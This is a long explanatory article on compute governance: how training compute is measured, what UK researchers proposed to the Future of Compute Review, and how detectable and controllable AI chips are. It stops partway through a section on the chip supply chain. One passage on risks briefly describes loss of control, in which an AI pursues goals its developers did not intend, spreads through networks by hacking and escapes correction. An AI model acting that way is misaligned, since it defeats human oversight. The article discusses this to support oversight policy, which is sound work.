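# Compute governance as a way to reduce AI risk: proposals and evidence from UK and European research

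## What is compute, and what does governing it mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Compute governance is the use of compute as a point of oversight in AI policy. A company that wants to build one of the most capable AI models has to buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips and run them for weeks or months. A government that knows who holds those chips therefore knows something about who could build such a model. If it can also grant or refuse access to the chips, it has some influence over whether the model is built.

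Researchers in the UK have argued since the early 2020s that governing compute is one of the more workable ways to manage the risks of advanced AI, because chips are physical and countable, and very few companies can make the best ones. Data and software, by contrast, can be copied freely. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of the hardware and what it does.

### Inputs, chips and data centres

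In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, which for a language model is mostly text. Algorithms are the instructions, including the model's design and the procedure that trains it. Compute carries out those instructions. All three depend on people, whose ideas can partly replace hardware. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors, but their design let later developers get far more capability out of each chip. Rules about hardware therefore become somewhat less effective as algorithms improve.

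An AI chip here means a high-end processor designed or sold for AI work in data centres. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers developed to draw images. Between about 2010 and 2012, researchers found that GPUs also suited neural networks, because both kinds of work consist of enormous numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time. Nvidia dominates the market. Google designs its own equivalent, the TPU, and Amazon's is called Trainium.

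The definition excludes nearly all computer chips. The 2024 report estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced that year, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre whose researchers co-wrote the report. Games consoles also contain GPUs, but the report's proposals concern industrial-scale computing.

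Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which hardware makers often write, confusingly, as "FLOPS". Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Newer chips have overtaken the H100, but analysts still use it as a yardstick.

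Companies install these chips in data centres, which the research group Epoch AI defines as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. The largest it knew of in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put its computing power at the equivalent of about 1.475 million H100s and the electrical capacity of its computing hardware at 1,246 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

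Epoch AI studies data centres largely using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible from above. It thinks four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Outsiders can therefore find the largest sites and roughly estimate their size. They can learn much less about what the sites are used for, because one data centre can run many jobs at once for many users.

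### Training and inference

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In the main phase of training a language model, software feeds in a stretch of text and the model predicts what comes next. The software then measures the error, works out how each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers then refine the model, for instance by training it further on human ratings of its answers. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that this refinement typically took much less compute than the main phase. But a year later Erben and colleagues found that the boundaries between phases were blurring, as developers turned to methods in which a model generates some of its own training material.

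Inference is the use of the finished model. Each question to a chatbot sets off an inference job, which uses very little compute compared with a training run. Even so, Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already used most AI compute overall, and cited an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

Training and inference present different challenges for overseeing AI. A large training run is one long job on thousands of closely linked chips, and it happens before the model exists. Inference consists of many small jobs, and anyone with a copy of a model can run it on comparatively little hardware. Most proposals for compute governance have therefore started with training.

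### Counting the operations

For language models a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. On the way forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The way back takes about twice as many, 4N, because the software has to work out how the error depends on both the parameters and the signals passing between the model's layers. That makes 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

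Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that language-model training achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's top speed in practice. At 40%, this run would take about 500 years on a single H100, or about three months on 2,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 80 times as much as this run.

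Inference can eventually use more compute than training. It needs only the forward pass, at 2N operations per token, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. In the example, that is 45 trillion tokens, which a popular product could process quickly.

Erben and colleagues tested this rough formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose developer, Meta, published the details. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must count only the active ones. The formula also underestimates compute when most of the training texts are very long.

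A second method estimates compute from the hardware. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, lets developers multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved. The annex accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Having both methods is useful to a regulator because a false declaration would have to fit both the model's design, which the first method uses, and the data centre's records, which the second uses.

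Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, even data it later discards, but excludes exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge for the staff. These choices have legal consequences when a law imposes duties based on a model's training compute, as the AI Act does above 10^25 FLOP.

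### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the broadest definition of compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 report. They define it as a government's use of compute to pursue any AI policy goal, such as limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry or competing with another state. The full report groups the possible uses by the capacity they give policymakers.

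*Visibility* is the ability to see who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. A government might require cloud companies, which rent out chips over the internet, to identify their largest customers and report very large computing jobs. Sastry and colleagues point out that authorities must learn of a violation before they can enforce a law on safety measures for frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. At present, authorities often depend on developers to report their own violations.

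*Allocation* is the ability to influence which AI systems get built, and who builds them, by changing who has compute. A state that owns a supercomputer can give time on it to university researchers who could not otherwise afford the chips, for work on public health or on defences against the misuse of AI.

*Enforcement* is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. If a developer trains a model without the safety tests required by law, the authorities could order its cloud company to stop supplying compute.

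Cutting off a customer is also a kind of allocation, and the paper acknowledges that its categories, which were arrived at by trial and error, overlap. They still help distinguish modest proposals, such as reporting rules that leave a developer free to carry on, from ambitious ones, such as a power to stop a training run. Visibility also comes first in practice, because a government that cannot see who is using large amounts of compute will struggle to direct or withhold it sensibly.

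### Reducing risk, as against other aims

Governments intervened in compute well before most of them worried about dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues count about $50 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing in the United States and a similar sum in the EU. Japan has spent nearly $1 billion on one supercomputer, and the UK, the EU and the United States have all put public money into computing for AI researchers. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them, mainly to hold back China's military technology.

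Those policies are concerned with who has the chips, whether the aim is to increase a country's own supply or to limit an adversary's. A policy for reducing risk has to address what any holder is about to do with them, and it applies to a country's own leading companies as much as to foreign ones. These aims can conflict. Some critics of the American export controls fear that they will speed up China's efforts to make its own advanced chips, which would leave other countries with less leverage over Chinese AI later. Others reply that China was already committed to making them. Subsidies create a milder conflict, because each new public or private cluster is another one for regulators to track.

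Acting early is also unusually important for reducing risk. Most product regulation penalises harm after it happens, and Heim and colleagues think this is right for many of the problems AI causes, but not for harm too large for anyone to compensate. Sastry and colleagues add that a trained model is a file, which thieves can steal or its owner can publish. Training is the last stage at which regulators can oversee the model while it is still in one place, because once copies are in circulation they can't expect to find them all.

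Advocates of compute governance are concerned about three kinds of danger. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of a capable model to cause harm, for example to design a pathogen, write malicious software or monitor a whole population. *Accidents* are unintended failures, which matter most where AI helps to run systems such as power grids. *Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it. Sastry and colleagues describe a model that spreads through computer networks by hacking, and cite warnings that mismanaging AI could lead to human disempowerment or extinction. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also considers a slower loss of control, in which people hand over a growing number of important decisions to AI.

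The case for governing compute to reduce these dangers rests on the expectation that they grow with a model's general capability, and that capability grows with the compute used in training. Compute governance fails where that expectation is wrong. For example, a small specialised model can be dangerous in its own field. Heim and colleagues accept that compute governance is best suited to risks from a small number of models that need a lot of compute. It would do little about, say, a biased recruitment program that runs on ordinary hardware.

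### The organisations behind the proposals

Most of the British work comes from a few institutions. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford in 2018. It became an independent non-profit in 2021, is now based in London, and lists compute governance among its four main research questions. CLTR is an independent think tank in Whitehall that advises the British government on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biotechnology. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity includes both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which works on the nature, ethics and impact of AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), led by the political scientist Robert Trager and the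 machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, combines technical and policy research and has published repeatedly on how states could verify each other's use of compute.

Researchers from GovAI, both Cambridge centres and AIGI wrote the 2024 report together with several employees of OpenAI, a company that any such rules would bind. Heim and colleagues raise the OpenAI connection themselves and call suspicion about it healthy. The overlap among the other institutions deserves similar caution, because when several of them recommend the same measure, the same few people may have written all the recommendations.

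## How did UK researchers come to make compute a priority?

A small group of people who often wrote together developed the British case for governing compute between 2021 and early 2024, in papers, consultation responses and briefings. Their first worry was that governments knew too little about AI to regulate it, and compute appealed to them because a government could measure it. Compute became a priority for several of them, but it is less clear that it became one for their employers. The British government of the time mostly wanted to know how the country could get more compute.

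### Before the British proposals

An early statement of the idea came from the United States. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) argued that most writers on AI's effects on society had overlooked hardware. The typical account, such as a 2016 White House report, named more powerful computers as one cause of recent progress without discussing them further.

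Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, agreed that computing power mattered. Researchers worked out the basic theory of neural networks from the 1950s onwards, but the computers of the time were too weak to do much with it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet became the first system to bring the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest below 25%. By then researchers had a collection of 14 million labelled images and chips fast enough to train a network on them, and the images would not have been enough without the chips.

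But Hwang thought that the type of chip and its origin mattered too. A chip designed for one task outperforms a general-purpose chip at that task but is harder to adapt. The best chips for training may also be poorly suited to inference, so hardware influences who can build a system and where it can run. And because chips come from an international supply chain that governments consider important to national security, trade and industrial policy directly affect AI. Hwang therefore saw hardware as a possible policy instrument for addressing mass surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states. Later British authors made a similar case for using hardware this way, but put more weight on the danger from the most capable models.

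In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) considered hardware while asking how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their own systems. Their many recommendations included measuring more precisely how much compute AI projects use, and publicly funding compute for academics, who could then test companies' claims themselves. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's CSER. Both later helped write the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues.

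A year later, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) described the problem that compute would later seem to solve. Jess Whittlestone was then at CSER, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI company. They argued that technical progress kept surprising governments, which had been slow to respond to facial recognition and deepfakes (faked videos made with AI). Officials relied on occasional meetings with experts, but they needed a steady supply of figures like those they already have for inflation or road traffic. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to regularly measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, so that trends would show. They predicted that otherwise companies would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and ill-informed laws.

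Compute is a small part of this plan. The last of the eight pilot projects suggested in the summary is to monitor who controls the main inputs to AI: talent, data, and computing resources along with the means to produce them. This would help a government learn which companies it might need to regulate and where it could intervene. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should test products that any customer could buy, and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. But within two years, Whittlestone was asking the government to consider making companies disclose some internal information, by reporting their largest training runs.

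### Evidence to the Future of Compute Review

A review of Britain's computing needs prompted that change. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, promised it would produce a "long-term plan for UK compute", according to ITPro's *UK gov to launch ten-year compute review*. Ministers appointed a panel of five under Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. The panel was to work out what compute the UK would need over the next decade, which cost-effective measures would supply it, and how compute could help make the country a "science superpower".

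The panel's brief was about the supply of compute, but its public call for evidence included a question about the risks of compute being used more widely and how to reduce them. Two groups of AI governance researchers used that question to argue for oversight.

The first group wrote *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022). Its members were Whittlestone, who had moved to CLTR; Avin and Katherine Collins, both at Cambridge; and Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic. One of their two recommendations was to give academics more compute, especially for work on safety and on beneficial uses of AI. They reasoned that whoever has large-scale compute will shape what AI becomes, and that academics with enough of it could scrutinise commercial research.

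Their other recommendation was that the review consider how the government could monitor and govern the use of compute across AI development, including in private companies. They proposed a tiered system "indexed" to compute, with the degree of oversight depending on how much compute a developer used. Compute would help with both of the government's difficulties, since it could reveal potentially risky projects and give officials a practical way to influence them. They also made the now familiar argument that compute is easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent.

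GovAI sent its own evidence in August 2022. In *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) argued that the amount of compute used to train a model is a rough guide to how much care the model deserves, because capability and risk both tend to grow with training compute. The quantity and quality of data also affect performance, but there was no agreed measure of quality.

They supported this with figures showing that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and had grown 55 million-fold in 12 years. The world's fastest supercomputer had become only 245 times faster in the same period. The GPU computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years, or grown about 28-fold over 12 years. Most of the growth in training compute had therefore come from spending, as developers bought or rented more chips, and more specialised ones,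 and ran them for longer. Training PaLM, a Google language model, took 64 days on thousands of chips and would have cost between $9 million and $23 million at cloud prices. Every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. Heim and Anderljung did not expect such growth to continue indefinitely, because it would become too expensive.

Their five recommendations were more cautious than this argument might suggest. They asked the review to:

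- consider how best to support academic AI research, which might mean giving researchers money instead of compute;
- encourage developers to offer risky models through "structured access", in which users send requests to a model on the developer's computers and never hold a copy;
- help researchers outside the companies to study powerful models;
- attach stricter review to larger allocations of public compute, if the government set up a fund to provide it;
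- work with allies to secure the supply of chips.

Only the fourth treats compute as a means of control, and it would have applied only to state-provided compute. Heim and Anderljung also predicted that training compute could become an important factor in deciding how heavily to regulate future systems.

To show how people could misuse AI, they described scientists who had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules. It proposed several that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. A specialised system like this need not be large, so the example is a better argument for controlling access to models than for watching big training runs.

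### What the review recommended

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, describes the UK as falling behind. The country had 1.3% of the world's computing capacity, measured by the 500 fastest supercomputers, and its best public machine, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th. Academics had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the standard for AI work. One Italian supercomputer had about 14,000, and Meta used 21,400 in 2022.

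The panel made ten recommendations:

1. Publish a ten-year vision for compute and a plan to carry it out.
2. Create a national body to coordinate public computing.
3. Help more people and businesses to use compute.
4. Build an "exascale" computer, capable of 10^18 operations per second, by 2026.
5. Make public computing easier to use through the cloud.
6. Set up an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top AI chips by summer 2023.
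7. Limit the environmental cost of computing.
8. Train and keep skilled staff.
9. Give guidance on security.
10. Work with other countries.

None of the ten concerns what people may do with large amounts of compute. The ninth is about protecting computers and data from intruders.

The panel did discuss the subject in one paragraph of the chapter on infrastructure. It acknowledged that "compute-intensive applications of AI pose novel risks" and suggested that the government might consider ethical and safety oversight of AI research. It also said that public investment in compute could support research into technical ways to monitor and verify how developers use compute to train and run advanced AI. This was close to what the researchers had mainly wanted, but the panel raised it as a possibility and did not include it in the recommendations.

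The UK government promised about £900 million for an exascale computer in the spring Budget, according to the Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*.

### The joint reply

The researchers combined to answer the review. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called it "a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance". Besides Whittlestone and Avin, the signatories were Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the plan for an AI Research Resource, which several of them had supported in their evidence, and put forward four ideas for the government to explore:

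- Researchers who want larger amounts of public compute would have to show that they will use it responsibly or accept outside review.
- AI companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, and might one day need a licence for them.
- Compute providers would have to know who their largest AI customers are, as banks must.
- The AI Research Resource would give academics access to companies' trained models as well as to chips.

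GovAI's evidence had already included the first and last of these. The other two went much further, because they would put duties on private companies that had received nothing from the state. The public mood had changed in the meantime. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the signatories wrote that it and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had drawn more public attention than any earlier advance in AI. They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had recently said that governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale".

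The signatories responded to the charge of overregulation by saying that their proposals would affect very few people. Most scientific and commercial computing does not involve training large general-purpose models, and a customer check would apply to only a handful of buyers. They suggested starting with a voluntary trial in which companies that already took safety seriously would report their training runs.

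The signatories' criticism of the review was mostly fair. The panel had asked about risks, received detailed answers, and recommended nothing in response. But the signatories exaggerated in saying that the review did not address how compute might be governed, since its paragraph on monitoring and verification did so briefly. The panel was also not an obvious choice to design rules for AI companies, because ministers had asked it about the country's need for compute.

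The review had found that only a few large companies, most of them foreign, could build the biggest models. In their joint reply, Whittlestone and colleagues wrote that Britain could show international leadership, but they did not explain how a British reporting rule would apply to a training run in an American data centre. If it could not, the rule would have been useful mainly as an example to other countries.

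### The 2023 briefing and the Bletchley summit

Whittlestone and Avin soon wrote for British policymakers again, contributing to a briefing that CLTR published in August 2023 with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design and training, first use, and long-term spread through society. For each stage, it listed measures that would help the government understand AI, promote good practice or enforce rules.

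Compute appears in the details of these lists. Developers might tell the government how much compute they used to train a model, along with its purpose, test results and data. A licensing scheme might use compute thresholds, as well as capability tests, the algorithm's design and the intended use. The government might restrict exports of advanced chips. It might also provide public compute, with tighter conditions for larger users, so that a few companies would not own all the most powerful models.

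But none of the nine headline recommendations mentions compute. They cover measures such as reporting on models, collecting reports of accidents, labelling AI-generated content, and keeping AI agents out of critical systems such as power supply. Janjeva and colleagues also warned against relying on proxies such as a model's size or the money invested in it, because future models might learn more efficiently. They preferred to find out directly what models can do. The warning also applies to training compute, another such proxy. Two of the briefing's five authors had signed the joint reply a few months earlier, but even they treated compute as one tool among many when writing about AI risk as a whole.

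The briefing was partly preparation for the AI safety summit that the government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first large meeting of governments about frontier AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the summit's main results as a joint declaration and the announcement of a British AI Safety Institute, neither of which was a measure to govern compute. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, studies and tests models, which is closer to what Janjeva and colleagues had put first.

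### Authorship and independence

The longest statement of the case, the February 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, came three months after Bletchley. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, four at GovAI and four at Cambridge, and the others worked at Oxford and at institutions outside Britain. None came from CLTR, although Whittlestone had been the first-named author of both the 2022 evidence and the joint reply. The 19 agreed that compute gives governments a way to act but disagreed about which mechanisms are desirable, so the report is not a list of demands that they all support.

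The joint reply also needs careful attribution, because the organisations presented it differently. GovAI published the text by Whittlestone and colleagues with a note that the views were the authors' and not GovAI's. CLTR posted it without such a note, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced it as a joint response from all four organisations, including OpenAI. In the evidence it submitted in its own name in August 2022, GovAI had not asked for reporting of training runs or checks on cloud customers, so on this record the stronger proposals came from individuals.

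These documents share several authors. Avin helped write the 2020 report on verifiable claims, the 2022 evidence, the joint reply, the briefing and the 2024 report. Heim, Anderljung and Sastry signed both the reply and the 2024 report. The organisations are also still linked. GovAI's board includes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Toby Ord of AIGI, and some GovAI visiting researchers moved to CLTR in 2025. Agreement among these documents is therefore weak evidence that the proposals are sound.

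The OpenAI and Anthropic affiliations of some authors raise a different concern, because those companies had a stake in any reporting or licensing rule. A company might want a weak rule, or it might welcome a demanding one that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. The reply's fourth proposal comes closest to benefiting an employer directly, because a public body would have arranged access to commercial models of the kind OpenAI sells. Readers have good reason to look closely at where these authors would set a threshold and who would pay for compliance.

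These ties to industry do not show that the proposals are wrong, or that the companies dictated them. Anyone can independently check how many firms make advanced chips, or how fast training compute has grown. Company employees also know things about large training runs that outsiders would struggle to learn. The review that the advocates of regulation criticised had industry ties too. A Google vice president chaired it, and its panel included a director of the trade body techUK and a managing director of the consultancy Accenture. The panel called for wider use of commercial cloud computing, which Google sells.

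### Where the emphasis lies now

GovAI has since expanded into other areas. It still names compute governance among its main research questions, but its *Annual Report 2025* describes six areas of work that do not include compute: risk management in AI companies, modelling threats such as bioterrorism, American policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design, and the governance of AI agents. For 2026, GovAI planned to add research on society's resilience to AI, states' use of AI, the automation of AI research, and economic growth. Anderljung, now its director of policy and research, still lists compute governance as a personal interest.

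Compute does appear within these areas. Of the 28 papers and reports that GovAI lists for 2025, about four deal with it directly. One forecasts how many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2028, and another traces the growth of AI supercomputers. A third, by Ord, considers what it means for regulation that developers now get better results by using more compute for inference. The fourth finds that a data centre costs about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States.

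This work differs from the documents of 2022 and 2023, which argued that governments should pay attention to compute. By 2025 the EU had a compute threshold in law, and researchers could study how well it would work. The apparent loss of interest may therefore partly reflect success. GovAI's priorities have also moved towards the safety policies of AI companies and towards Washington, where it planned to open an office in 2026.

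AIGI, at Oxford, has stayed more focused on hardware through its work on verification between states. The 2023 panel had mentioned monitoring and verification in one sentence, as something the government might fund.

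## Is compute easier to govern than data or algorithms?

The case for governing compute depends on an argument that Sastry and colleagues set out at length in their 2024 report. It has four premises:

1. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute, and more compute makes them more capable.
2. Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, its holders can exclude other people from it, it can be measured, and very few companies make it.
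3. Data, algorithms and skilled people have these properties to a lesser degree.
4. Rules on how people use finished models would not be enough to prevent the most severe harms.

The conclusion is that where governments have good reason to control what goes into AI, compute is the best input to control. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on the four properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

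| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Evidence published since 2024 makes it possible to check the first column.

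### Does compute drive capability?

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton reviewed the field's history since the 1950s. He argued that researchers had repeatedly made quick progress by building their own knowledge into their systems, but that the larger breakthroughs came from simple methods that could use more and more compute.

Work on "scaling laws" put numbers on this idea. Researchers train many versions of a model with the same basic design, vary the compute, and record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law:

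L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the results. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. A developer that wants steady improvement therefore has to keep multiplying its compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found a differently shaped curve, but still a strong return on extra compute.

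These experiments keep the design fixed, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than a list of famous models, whose developers often had the best staff as well as the most chips. But the experiments predict loss, while governments care about what a model can do. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Critics say this is partly an effect of scoring, because a mathematics test that gives no marks for nearly correct answers hides gradual progress. Others reply that exactly correct answers are what matter in practice, and that it is hard to identify in advance a smoother measure that predicts them. Either way, a regulator can't tell from a model's training compute whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

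Before 2010, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as hardware became cheaper. Heim and Anderljung told the compute review that the doubling time fell to about six months after 2010. Growth has since continued at a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, and training costs have risen 3.5-fold each year.

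Compute also influenced who could build these models. Sastry and colleagues report that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

Training compute is only part of the explanation, however. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Since Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period, new methods and heavier use of compute for inference probably explain much of the faster progress. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is biased because it considers only deep learning, the branch of AI based on large neural networks, which needs more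 compute than most others. They do not claim that the first premise holds for every AI system, but it is well supported for large general-purpose models.

### Detectability

When Sastry and colleagues wrote their report, an AI supercomputer used up to dozens of megawatts. Their example, an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, would draw a little over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The largest sites are now about 40 times that size. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first by electrical capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI's other estimate for Colossus 2 is higher, but the difference is within its usual margin of error.

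According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so outsiders have plenty of time to notice it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the construction of a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Builders were clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Two of the zones later had the amount of cooling equipment that AI chips need, and the third did not. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was in use by June 2025 because coloured streaks in the images suggested that the fans on its cooling towers were turning. Later clues included water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside another building. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated capacity of 170 megawatts and computing power equal to 81,000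 H100s. To estimate the computing power, Epoch AI also needed company statements, evidence about which chips Huawei had available, and a report of how full the local server racks were.

The method works much less well for smaller sites. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Epoch AI looks mainly for sites planned to reach at least 100 megawatts, and doubts that it has missed many as large as the biggest ones it lists. Sastry and colleagues add that a government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing. A rating of high detectability is therefore fair for the few sites that can train the largest models, but not for most of the world's AI chips.

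### Excludability

A chip can do only so much work at a time, so one person's use of it leaves less for everyone else. Whoever holds it can also keep other people out by controlling its network connection or, if necessary, unplugging it. Hackers may break in, but the holder can expel them after discovering them.

A file has neither property, because anyone who downloads it can easily copy it. Copyright, contracts and criminal law can be used against copying, but they work poorly across borders. In the 1970s the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Developers can keep files secret, which may be why Sastry and colleagues rate data and trained models as medium, but one leak can permanently end that secrecy.

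American export controls have since tested the claim that governments can keep chips from particular users. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

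This is a serious failure of enforcement, but the controls may still have had a large effect. By the same group's estimate, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Some of that difference must come from American companies' spending power. The smuggled chips would amount to about 3% of the world total. Smugglers had to obtain and move every chip, whereas one successful theft would have been enough if the Chinese buyers had wanted a file.

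The smuggling exposes a weakness in the argument. Sastry and colleagues mostly describe how whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, which is easy. But a government that wants to exclude a foreign user depends on every distributor and reseller in the supply chain, and some of them earn more by breaking the rules.

### Quantifiability

Chips are easy to count, and manufacturers publish each chip's speed, memory, and rate of data exchange with other chips. Talent is much harder to measure. A scientist's citation count gives some indication of productivity, but it varies between fields and favours older people.

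Analysts compare different chips by converting them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's recent TPUs performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

How two chips compare can depend on the unit used to measure them. Epoch AI compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000. Nvidia's chip offered about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, but the two were equal in how much data they could move to and from memory per dollar, which is the bottleneck in much inference work. An export rule or chip register that counts only operations would therefore understate the Huawei chip's capability for some purposes.

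Even the number of chips is uncertain, because manufacturers do not consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue, prices and press reports, and the upper end of most of its ranges is about twice the lower end. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. A government could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring companies to report their chip sales.

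Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A developer's statement that a training run used a certain number of FLOP depends on its own records, and the same hardware could have been used to serve customers during that time. This uncertainty affects a lot of hardware, because Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Verifying a chip's past use requires either a cooperative data-centre owner or technology that can do the checking. Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as easy to measure, report and verify therefore fits the chips themselves better than their past use.

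### The supply chain

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Nvidia designs the chip but has no factory to make it. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon discs using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The leading suppliers include the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

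The chip supply chain is most concentrated in lithography, the printing of the circuits. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, ASML was the only maker of EUV machines, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Dutch government licenses their export, which gives one EU country unusual influence.

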